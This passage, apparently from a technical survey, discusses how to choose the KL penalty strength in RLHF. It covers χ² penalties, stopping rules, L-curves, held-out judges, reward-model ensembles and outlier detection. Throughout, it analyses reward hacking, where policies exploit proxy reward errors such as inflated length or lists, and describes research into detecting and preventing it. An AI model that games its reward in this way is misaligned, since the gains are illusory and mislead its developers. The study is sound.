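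The bound therefore also has one term that favors a small β and one that favors a large β. Aminian and colleagues discuss the best compromise but give no formula for it. The bound is also uninformative unless the reward error is small. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, if the best responses by either measure make up 1% of π₀'s output, √ε must be below 0.05 to keep the error term alone under 1.

Their experiment supports the qualitative conclusion. They generated responses to adversarial prompts with a 1-billion-parameter model, selected among them with a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model's judgments in place of the true reward. With the weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and softer selection made the drop smaller.

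### Correlated proxies and the χ² penalty

A correlation is easier to estimate than a sub-Gaussian scale. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set the penalty from the correlation between proxy and true reward over π₀'s responses. Call it q (they write r, which already stands for the proxy reward here). Their penalty uses the χ² divergence instead of KL:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

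The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's own responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalizes a policy far less for making a rare response common. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to 1% contributes about 0.09 nats to KL but 100 to χ².

The argument starts by putting both rewards on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1 under π₀. The standardized proxy minus q times the standardized true reward then has variance 1 − q². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging gives

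gain in T / σ_T ≥ (1/q) · [gain in r / σ − √(1 − q²)·√χ²],

where σ and σ_T are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under π₀. The best guarantee comes from maximizing

E[proxy reward] − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − q²).

The penalty is on the square root of χ². The result needs only finite variances, so it also covers many heavy-tailed errors, for which no KL coefficient works. The strength falls slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.87σ at q = 0.5 to 0.44σ at q = 0.9.

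Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case. Any standardized true reward with correlation q is q times the standardized proxy plus √(1 − q²) times a second part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst second part is the one that gives low values to exactly the responses the policy has made more common. Writing m for the policy's average standardized proxy reward, the policy should maximize

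q·m − √(1 − q²)·√(χ² − m²).

Subtracting m² removes the part of the movement that follows the proxy. The value of q already determines how that part affects the true reward. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty strength is √(1 − q²)/q, which is 1.73 at q = 0.5 and 0.48 at q = 0.9.

Both methods do remarkably well in the four-response example, where q is 0.66.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | True reward | Guaranteed |
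|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0.65 | – |
| KL penalty, best β | 29% | 31% | 34% | 5.6% | 0.83 | – |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 0% | 31% | 61% | 7.6% | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0% | 42% | 53% | 5.6% | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Neither method needs a search, and both beat the best possible KL coefficient. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), the χ² divergence lets the policy shift much of its probability from A to C before D dominates. The guarantee is exact for the policy that Liu and colleagues' objective selects, because that policy multiplies each response's probability by a number proportional to its proxy reward.

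With many prompts, the guarantee can be useless even if the correlation is high. For every q, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound. In these cases, some of the proxy's variation is between prompts, which the policy can't choose. Only the correlation among responses to the same prompt is useful for fine-tuning, as with the zero-covariance condition.

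### What the experiments tested

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a glucose-control task, a small grid world and RLHF. With the best coefficient for each penalty, χ² gave the higher true reward in all but the pandemic simulator. In the RLHF test, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They tried nine coefficients from 0.00008 to 0.8 for each penalty, with five random seeds per coefficient.

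| | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best coefficient | 0.0008 | 0.025 |
| Median gold reward there (reference policy: 16.37) | 16.94 | 16.81 |
| Coefficients that beat the reference policy | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Median win rate against the reference policy | 52.8% | 51.5% |
| Range of win rates over seeds | 52.0–54.0% | 11.9–53.8% |

Without a penalty, the gold reward collapsed to 9.16. χ² gives only a small gain at the best setting, but its wider range of workable coefficients matters more to a developer who has to choose one. Every χ² coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08 beat the reference policy, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at KL's best coefficient, one of the five runs severely exploited the reward model.

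These runs did not test the formula for λ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficient by a sweep and report no value of q for the language model. Their RLHF code also penalized χ² instead of its square root. A coefficient c on χ² has the same local effect as a coefficient of 2c√χ² on the square root, so comparing the best value of 0.0008 with the formula would require the trained policy's χ² as well as q.

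Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across several environments, and higher average rewards with less variance over a wide range of correlations. But they treat q as a setting that trades robustness against trust in the proxy, so a developer without an estimate of q would be tuning q instead of β.

### Stopping when the proxy's gains get too small

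In an inverse problem, a known noise level can also determine when to stop an iteration. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a stopping rule for reinforcement learning. They treat the two rewards as vectors and assume a known upper bound θ on the angle between them. Each policy is also a vector, which lists how often it takes each action in each situation. Training should stop at the first step where

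gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector).

Below this threshold, some reward within the angle θ of the proxy would fall if training continued. Above it, every such reward rises. (The published pseudocode has the inequality backwards and continues while the gain is small.)

The cosine of an angle between vectors works like a correlation, and sin θ corresponds to √(1 − q²), so the threshold has the same form as Laidlaw and colleagues' λ. But √χ² weights each response by its rarity under π₀, while Karwowski and colleagues use ordinary distance, which treats all responses alike. In the four-response example, the correlation under π₀ is 0.66 but the angle is 129°, because D counts as much as A. Once the angle can exceed 90°, no step is guaranteed to be safe. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are nonsense that π₀ almost never produces,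 and they would dominate the angle.

In small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, rewards and optimization strength. The rule prevented the fall every time by stopping training early. This also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any plausible true reward could fall. If θ is too small, the rule no longer protects against the fall, and the policy can end up as bad as one trained without any stopping rule.

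### The error where the policy ends up

All of these rules measure the error on π₀'s responses or assume something about its tail. The trained policy produces different responses, and Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much worse the error can be there:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the training distribution.

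Here χ² measures how much the policy's prompts and responses differ from those in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues split the factor into one part for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses.

The bound can be almost exact. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million response was overrated by 6, the root-mean-square error on π₀'s responses was 0.006. At β = 0.2, the factor is 42, and the bound and the policy's average error are both 0.25. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 1,000, and both are about 6.

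The factor grows very quickly with KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least exp(K), so the factor is at least exp(K/2) for a policy K nats from the training distribution. At 10 nats, this lower bound is about 148. For a normal distribution shifted by tilting, the factor is exp(K), or about 22,000 at 10 nats. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the average error at 10 nats can rise by at most √20 s, or about 4.5s. The rule β = s/√(2K*) therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about the tail, which nobody can check by measuring the typical error.

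A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this problem if it knows only the typical error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any method there are a true reward and a reward model for which the regret is at least

¼ · √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on π₀'s responses,

where χ² is now the largest divergence allowed for the comparison policy, and 1 + χ² is at least 16. If the comparison policy produces only the best 1% of responses, 1 + χ² is 100 and the worst-case regret is at least 2.5 times the typical error. Huang and colleagues also give a method with a χ² penalty that matches this limit up to a constant. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy kept rising or leveled off as it drew more responses, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n eventually fell. The developer still has to set its regularization parameter.

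### Estimating the error

Pairwise labels don't reveal the error directly, as Tang and colleagues note. Even the reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret. InstructGPT's reward model predicted labelers' choices roughly 73% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other. If every comparison were equally hard, a perfect model would predict 84% of choices, because two labelers who each side with the majority 84% of the time agree 73% of the time. If about half of the comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, a perfect model would reach 73%. InstructGPT's reward model could therefore be nearly perfect or considerably worse.

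Repeated labels would separate these cases. If many people judge the same pair, the log odds of their choices estimate the true difference in reward, which the developer can compare with the difference in the reward model's scores. Like repeated measurements in an inverse problem, repeated labels can't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

To estimate q, a developer could ask people to rate several of π₀'s responses to each prompt and correlate the ratings with the proxy's scores within prompts. Noise in the ratings makes this correlation too low, but two independent ratings of each response allow a correction. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5 and the proxy correlates with a single rating at 0.5, the corrected estimate of q is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. An estimate of the proxy's mean squared error also gives a bound, since Laidlaw and colleagues show that q is at least 1 − ε if this error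 is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward.

None of these estimates is reliable for rare responses. In the four-response example, a sample of 100 responses from π₀ may well contain no D. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, so the formula for λ gives no penalty and the policy always produces D, which has a true reward of −3. The estimated s is also zero. Disagreement among several reward models can reveal some unreliable scores, but not errors the models share.

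Searching for overrated responses is a more promising way to find a value for s. A developer who found D and had people rate it would know that errors span at least 7 points, even without knowing how often π₀ produces D. In the example, setting s to half that range gave nearly the best β. But with a real reward model, a search may miss the worst errors, and a single absurd string that π₀ would almost never write could make s too large to be useful.

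The most relevant data are human ratings of responses from policies that have already moved away from π₀, because they measure the reward model's error on the kind of responses that fine-tuning produces. Tang and colleagues point out that adding such responses to the reward model's training data also reduces the χ² factor. But ratings of a trained policy's responses also measure its true reward, so a developer with ratings at several values of β could choose the best value without a rule based on s or q.

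## Looking for a corner in the reward–KL curve

Researchers already plot proxy reward against KL divergence for several values of β, but the curve usually has no corner, and a corner that does appear doesn't show whether the proxy reward is right. A developer therefore can't use the plot to choose β as they would use an L-curve, which it closely resembles and which, unlike the error-based rules, needs no estimate of the error. The plot is still useful for comparing training methods.

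### The plot researchers already draw

The classical L-curve plots the size of the solution against the residual. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, show that the right measure of size depends on the regularization method. Tikhonov regularization uses the solution's ordinary length, and the natural counterpart for a KL penalty is the KL divergence. The proxy reward replaces the residual, although it rises where a residual would fall.

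Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained 1-billion-parameter models at a range of KL coefficients on two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic-HH (replies in a dialogue). They plotted final reward against KL divergence to compare their new algorithm, KLQ, with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The two curves were very similar. Even after smoothing, the reward did not always rise with the divergence, which the researchers attributed to training noise. Such noise would make a corner hard to locate, because curvature depends on second derivatives, which amplify noise.

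GPT-4o mini, a language model, also compared the two algorithms' outputs on 32 prompts from each dataset. It preferred KLQ's outputs at every coefficient tested. The confidence intervals were wide, but if the preference is real, policies with nearly the same reward–KL curve differed in quality.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also sweeps β to compare methods, using a 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets. The method it proposes reaches higher rewards at lower divergences than the alternatives. But for that method, the plot shows divergence from a blend of the initial and current policies, so the horizontal positions are not strictly comparable.

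### Drawing the curve without training

An exact version of the curve requires no training runs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compute it from responses sampled from π₀, much as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. For n responses to a prompt with scores r₁, …, rₙ, each response gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).

The tilted policy's expected proxy reward is then approximately Σ wᵢrᵢ, and its KL divergence is approximately Σ wᵢ·ln(n·wᵢ). The researchers computed a benchmark curve this way for a summarization task and a safety task, drawing 10,000 responses per prompt and varying β from 0.01 to 10. Best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the curve everywhere, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. A bend in a curve drawn from trained policies may therefore come from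 the training algorithm.

This method produces an L-curve with little compute, but it can also create a false bend. The estimated divergence can't exceed ln n, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 responses, because the calculation treats the samples as the only possible responses. The estimated reward can't exceed the best sampled score. At small β the curve flattens because the estimates approach these limits, and a developer who mistook this for a corner would be choosing β based on the number of samples.

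Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using the curve to find the KL budget needed for a target reward. This works if the developer knows the right target, but with a learned reward they usually don't.

### No corner in the Gaussian case

If the proxy reward is Gaussian under π₀ with standard deviation σ, its gain over the reference policy is σ√(2K). Taking logarithms gives

ln(gain) = ln(σ√2) + ½·ln K,

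which is a straight line of slope ½. Its curvature is zero everywhere, so the L-curve method has nothing to select.

Errors in the reward shift this line without changing its shape. If the error is independent of the true reward and accounts for half of the proxy's variance, the divergence at every β is twice what it would be with a perfect reward model.

Other score distributions can bend the line. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain always equals β times the sum of two divergences, KL(π ‖ π₀) and KL(π₀ ‖ π). Since β is also the slope of the reward–KL curve on ordinary axes, the slope on log-log axes is

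KL(π ‖ π₀) / [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

In the Gaussian case the two divergences are equal, so the slope is ½. In the four-response example, where the rare response D has the top score but is really the worst, the slope stays between 0.50 and 0.58 as β falls from infinity to 0.5. Over the same range, the true reward rises from 0.65 to 0.83 and then falls to −1.55, but almost no sign of this is visible in the plot.

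### A bend in the wrong direction

A finite set of responses has a highest score, so a closer imitation of the L-curve is possible. The shortfall, which is the highest score minus the expected proxy reward, falls to zero as β does, like the residual in a problem that the solution can fit exactly. Writing S for the shortfall, V for the variance of the proxy reward under the tilted policy, and q for S/(βK), the curvature of ln K plotted against ln S is

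κ = [S²/(V·K) − q − q²] / (1 + q²)^(3/2).

The sign convention is the same as for the classical curve, where κ is positive at the corner of an L. The table gives the results for the four-response example.

| β | KL (nats) | Shortfall | Curvature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.13 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| 1.77 (best) | 0.15 | 2.78 | −0.06 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.22 | −0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 2.04 | 1.14 | −0.54 | −0.74 |
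| 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.55 |
| 0.25 | 4.55 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −2.97 |

The curvature is negative throughout. On the left of the plot, where β is small, the curve is nearly flat at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the divergence of a policy that always produces D. On the right it drops steeply toward zero. The bend points up and to the right, opposite to the corner of an L. Plotting the square root of the divergence, which behaves more like a distance, does not change the bend's direction.

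A developer who chose β at the sharpest bend anyway would set it to about 0.6. The resulting policy produces D about half the time and is much worse than the reference policy.

### What makes the classical corner

The same backward bend appears in inverse problems when the data contain no noise. Hansen's *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems* separates the curve into a part due to the exact data and a part due to the noise. With exact data, the solution gets longer as α falls until it reaches the length of the true solution, so the curve is mostly flat and drops only where the residual is large. With pure white noise, the length of the solution grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α while the residual barely changes, so the curve is very steep.

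Noisy data produce a curve with one leg of each kind, and the corner is where the amplified noise begins to outweigh the signal. In the earlier three-component problem, exact data would give solutions of length at most 1.41, but the noise increases the length of the unpenalized solution to 2.38.

Hansen also examined signal and noise separately, using a continuous approximation in which the data follow a power law in the singular values. The log-log curve had no corner for any of the five power laws tested, which ranged from white noise to smooth exact data. Combining signal and noise produces a corner because A shrinks the signal in some components until the noise, which A does not affect, dominates there. Dividing by small singular values then enlarges that noise.

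Preference fine-tuning has no corresponding step, because the optimizer treats the proxy reward as exact. If a terrible response and an excellent one have the same high score and are equally rare under the reference model, raising the probability of either by the same amount adds the same KL divergence.

Even in inverse problems, the corner marks where the solution starts to grow, which may not be where it starts to get worse. Hansen demonstrates this on a test problem with 64 unknowns and a very smooth true solution. Noise dominated every component of the data after the fourth, but the length of the solution would not have risen noticeably until the eleventh was included. The α at the corner was more than a million times too small. In the four-response example, the harm also begins at a divergence of only 0.15 nats, long before any visible change.

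### Bends on ordinary axes

Most published reward–KL plots have linear axes, on which the curve always flattens as the divergence grows. This flattening can look like a knee, but it happens even with a perfect reward model. Hansen notes that the classical L-curve is likewise convex on linear axes whatever the data, and gives this as a reason for using logarithmic axes.

The location of the knee also depends on the units of the reward. On ordinary axes, the size of the curvature is

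β³ / [V·(1 + β²)^(3/2)].

Multiplying all scores by c multiplies β by c and V by c², but the 1 in the formula stays the same. In the four-response example, when β is swept from 10 down to 0.25, the curvature is greatest at β = 10. Making all the scores and coefficients 10 times larger leaves every policy unchanged but moves the point of greatest curvature to the other end of the sweep.

Stopping when an extra nat adds less than one unit of reward has the same defect. The slope of the curve is β, so this rule always chooses β = 1. With the original scores in the example, this gives a true reward of 0.61. If the developer first doubles the scores, β = 1 corresponds to 0.5 in the old units, and the true reward is −1.55.

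Scaling both axes to fit the page removes the units but makes the position of the knee depend on the range of the sweep. One way to define the knee is as the point on the curve farthest from the straight line joining its two ends. For a Gaussian reward and a sweep that starts at π₀, this point is always at a quarter of the largest divergence, where β is twice the smallest value tried. Ending the sweep at 8 nats instead of 40 therefore moves the knee from 10 nats to 2.

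### When a corner does appear

Log-log axes avoid both problems, and some score distributions do give a proper corner on them. Suppose D in the four-response example has a reference probability of one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, with the difference going to A. As β falls, the policy first moves almost entirely to C, which brings the KL divergence to about 1.7 nats. Moving to D raises the proxy reward by another 2 but adds 19 nats of divergence. The shortfall hardly changes over a wide range of β, and then the divergence rises sharply. The curvature is now positive around the turn and peaks at about 0.8, near β = 0.18.

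At that β the policy produces C more than 99% of the time, and its true reward is 1.99, almost the highest that any β gives, so the L-curve method works very well here. But the method would give the same β if D's score of 4 were correct, because the corner marks a gap between common responses with good scores and extremely rare ones with better scores. The policy would then rarely produce D, even though D would be twice as good as C.

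Real reward models may rarely produce such gaps. Kwa and colleagues found that scores on chat-model outputs were roughly normally distributed, and for such scores the log-log curve is nearly straight. Averaging over many prompts would also blur the corner, since the gap would fall at a different β for each prompt.

### One curve, two true rewards

The difficulty extends to every rule that uses only the proxy reward and the reference policy. In the original example, with D at 1%, D's true reward could be 4, as the proxy scores it, or −3, with the other three proxy scores correct in both cases. The proxy scores and π₀ are the same either way, so the tilted policies, their divergences and the reward–KL curve are too. Any such rule must therefore return the same β in both cases.

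| β | True reward if D is worth 4 | True reward if D is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.64 | 2.69 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 3.31 | −1.55 |
| near 0 | 4 | −3 |

The best achievable values are 4 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The best compromise is a β of 0.64, which falls short by about 1.3 in both cases, while any other β falls short by more in one of them. The loss has no upper limit if D can be arbitrarily bad, because the tilted policy always produces D some of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the true reward lost to proxy error at a given β. It contains exp(error/β), and estimating that term requires a second source of judgements, however many samples are drawn from π₀.

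Bakushinskii's theorem, which rules out worst-case convergence for any rule that ignores the noise level, also relies on data that are compatible with different truths. But it concerns the limit of vanishing noise and needs infinitely many dimensions, while the argument here needs only four responses and a single fixed error. The theorem's direct counterpart is false for preference fine-tuning. Always choosing the top-scoring response ignores the noise level, yet it falls short of the best true reward by at most twice the largest error on any response, so it converges to the best true reward as that error goes to zero.

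Large but rare errors in the reward model cause the problem. They barely change its typical error on π₀'s responses, so a developer who knew the typical error was tiny still could not tell whether an extremely rare, top-scoring response was the best or the worst.

### Could typical errors rescue the rule?

Rules that don't use the noise level often work in inverse problems despite the theorem. When An and Cai varied the noise in their samples over a wide range, the L-curve and GCV worked at relatively high noise levels but not at low ones, where the discrepancy principle remained stable. *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator* explains the successes by showing that, when the noise is sufficiently irregular, quantities computed from the data alone can track the total error of the solution.

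That explanation depends on knowing how A smooths, which lets an analyst tell noise from signal. The noise need not be white. Hansen reports tests with correlated noise in which the L-curve did better than GCV, which severely undersmoothed. Preference fine-tuning has no equivalent of A to restrict the true reward, which could in principle assign any values to responses, including the proxy's own scores.

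A developer could supply the missing restriction by assumption. They could assume that the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, like random measurement noise. But if those errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty keeps improving the true reward, so there is no interior optimum to find. Alternatively, they could assume that very high scores on extremely rare responses are always errors. This would justify the corner in the one-in-a-billion example, but it would mean discarding any rare response that really is excellent. It would also miss errors in common features, such as a bonus for length, which raise many scores a little and leave no gap.

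Several reward models would provide more information than one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors average out to zero on every response, optimizing the mean of n models achieves a true reward within order 1/√n of what a perfect reward model would give at the same β. They leave systematic biases to future work. If every model overrates D by 7, their average also overrates D by 7, and the reward–KL curve is the same as before.

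According to Kirisits and colleagues, a fundamental observation of regularization theory is that no quantitative error estimate is possible without prior information about the solution. For an inverse problem, that information can be as simple as knowing that the solution is smooth. For a reward model, it has to be about how good the highest-scoring responses are, but the reward–KL curve contains only their scores.

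## Cross-validation and held-out judges

Any rule for choosing β needs a source of judgements other than the proxy reward. Cross-validation provides one by testing a fit on data held out from it. Holding out data also works for choosing β, although the GCV formula for the Tikhonov parameter does not.

### Why GCV's formula does not carry over

GCV's shortcut for leave-one-out errors requires fitted values that depend linearly on the data, and it assumes that the noise has equal variance in every measurement. A reward model fails the first condition because it is a neural network, and its predictions are a highly nonlinear function of the comparisons. Preference data fail the second because the variance of a judge's choice depends on how much judges agree. If a fraction p of judges would prefer one response to another, a single judge's choice has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when judges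 are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% of them agree.

Ordinary cross-validation avoids both problems, but the held-out error would be no more help in choosing β than the fit itself, because neither has to change when β does. To run it, a developer could set aside a tenth of the comparisons, refit the reward model on the rest, and repeat this for each tenth.

The developer should therefore test the policy's outputs instead of the reward model's predictions. For each β, a judge that played no part in training scores the policy's responses, and the developer picks the β with the highest average score. Let j be the judge's score. As 1/β increases, the tilted policy's average judged reward changes at the rate Cov(j, r), just as its true reward changes at the rate Cov(T, r). Since j is the true reward plus the judge's error,

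Cov(j, r) = Cov(T, r) + Cov(judge's error, r).

The judged reward peaks at the right β if the judge's error is uncorrelated with the proxy reward among the policy's outputs. A very noisy judge can therefore still be useful if the developer collects more scores, and it is much better than a judge that shares the proxy's mistakes.

In the four-response example, the proxy overrates the rare response D by 7. The table shows what happens if the judge scores A, B and C correctly but shares part of this error.

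| Share of the error in the judge | Judge's score for D | β chosen | Judged reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 1.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A quarter | −1.25 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
| Three quarters | 2.25 | near 0 | 2.25 | −3 |

If the judge shares half of the reward model's error, the chosen policy is worse than the reference policy, whose true reward is 0.65. If it shares three quarters of the error, the judge rates D above every other response, and the judged reward never falls.

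### The bias in held-out comparisons

The most convenient held-out data are a random subset of the original comparisons. The responses in these comparisons usually come from π₀ or similar models, so they don't cover the responses that the new policy produces.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports how well a reward model predicted people's choices between responses from successively better models at Anthropic. The final reward model was right 74% of the time for the earliest responses, 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for responses from policies already trained with RLHF. It had trained on all three kinds of data, and the researchers thought its accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart. A reward model trained only on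 the earliest responses might do even worse on those from RLHF policies.

Reweighting can correct the bias in principle. If people rate n responses from π₀, the developer can weight each rating by exp(r/β) and use the weighted average to estimate the tilted policy's true reward. But these ratings are only about as informative as n/(1 + χ²) ratings of the tilted policy's own responses, where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from π₀. If the tilted policy's KL divergence from π₀ is K nats, this effective sample size is at most n·exp(−K). Ten thousand ratings are therefore equivalent to at most about 1,350 at 2 nats, 67 at 5 nats, and less than one at 10 nats.

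### Splitting the preference data

A second reward model trained on different comparisons can serve as a judge. It costs little to run and can score any response, including the new policy's. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one of the models, and scored the policies' responses with the other. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs and against a reward model of its own size in the other.

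Scores from the reward model used for training and the held-out reward model agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust. Because β was fixed at 0.001, these runs show the effect of longer training, not of a smaller β. The KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

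The same design works for a sweep over β. The developer should choose the β at which the second model's score peaks, which may be far from the β at which the two scores start to diverge. If the two models' errors are independent and Gaussian, the scores start to diverge as soon as the policy moves away from π₀, even though every reduction in β still improves the true reward.

Splitting the data makes each reward model slightly less accurate. According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. After choosing β, the developer can train a new reward model on all the comparisons. The new model's scores may have a different spread, so the developer should rescale β to match or keep the same KL budget instead.

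A more serious problem is that the two reward models might make the same errors. The two halves of the data contain the same kinds of responses, labeled by the same people, and both models start from the same kind of pretrained network. Bai and colleagues called their experiment inconclusive for this reason.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preference labels, and the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million.

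With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With the minimum or variance-penalized score from an ensemble, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold reward. A conservative ensemble therefore makes a small β much safer, though it doesn't determine which β to use.

Disagreement within the ensemble could also help a developer compare values of β without a gold reward. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial level. When they penalized the variance, it grew by only about 20%.

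Results with human preference data are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 models with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, those with a different pretraining seed scored its picks much lower than those that shared its seed. Reward models that share pretraining thus tend to overrate the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' split may therefore have understated overoptimization.

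They also trained policies at several KL coefficients and compared two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The policies showed more overoptimization when PaLM 2 judged them, with win rates falling at high KL divergence. A developer who relied on the larger reward model would probably have chosen too small a β.

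Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds gave better results than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. All ensemble members scored these changes as improvements.

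Reward models in an ensemble can share errors even when trained with different seeds, because they all learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into those regions, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

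### Warning signs inside the reward model

Some methods look for unusual activity inside the reward model instead of using a second judge. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed InfoRM, a reward model that first compresses each response into a short list of numbers. It learns to make these numbers predict human preferences while keeping as little other information about the text as possible. When a policy overoptimized this reward, many of its responses became outliers in the compressed space, far from those of the reference policy. The researchers measured this with a Cluster Separation Index and suggested using the index to tune parameters when no gold reward is available.

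A successor, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, gives a more precise measure. If s is the compressed form of a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix for the reference policy's responses, its squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference policy's responses vary little. If those responses have a Gaussian distribution, its square has a known chi-squared distribution, which can be used to calculate the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The method flags a response if that probability is below, say, 1%. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. It should be about 1% for the reference policy, and a developer could raise β or stop training if it climbs well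 above that.

The researchers tested the outlier pattern on four language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward model were much further from the reference distribution than normal ones. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer would have to train the kind used in the study.

These measures detect unusual responses, which may not be bad. In the four-response example, D would be just as unusual if it were truly the best response. The measures could also miss a small change that affects every response, such as a slight increase in length. They are therefore more useful for deciding which outputs people should check than for choosing β automatically.

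### Outside judges and fresh labels

A strong language model that has not seen the preference data is a better judge, but it can favor a response because of its position. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore gave PaLM 2 each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order, and took the majority. The judge may still share other biases with the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and only human judgments can reveal those.

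Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to policies saved at various points during training and choose between two policies' responses at every turn. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because, during training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. New human labels are therefore most informative when the prompts resemble those the finished model will receive.

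Fresh labels are also useful for training. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on newly collected comparisons. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had trained on both old and new comparisons. But a label used for training no longer provides an independent test, so a developer has to decide how many new labels to hold out.

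### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune for best-of-n and similar selection methods. A parameter θ sets how strongly the method favors high proxy scores. HedgeTune replaces each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses. The percentile of the selected response has a known probability density p_θ(u), which for best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Their main theorem states that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as θ increases, under three conditions:

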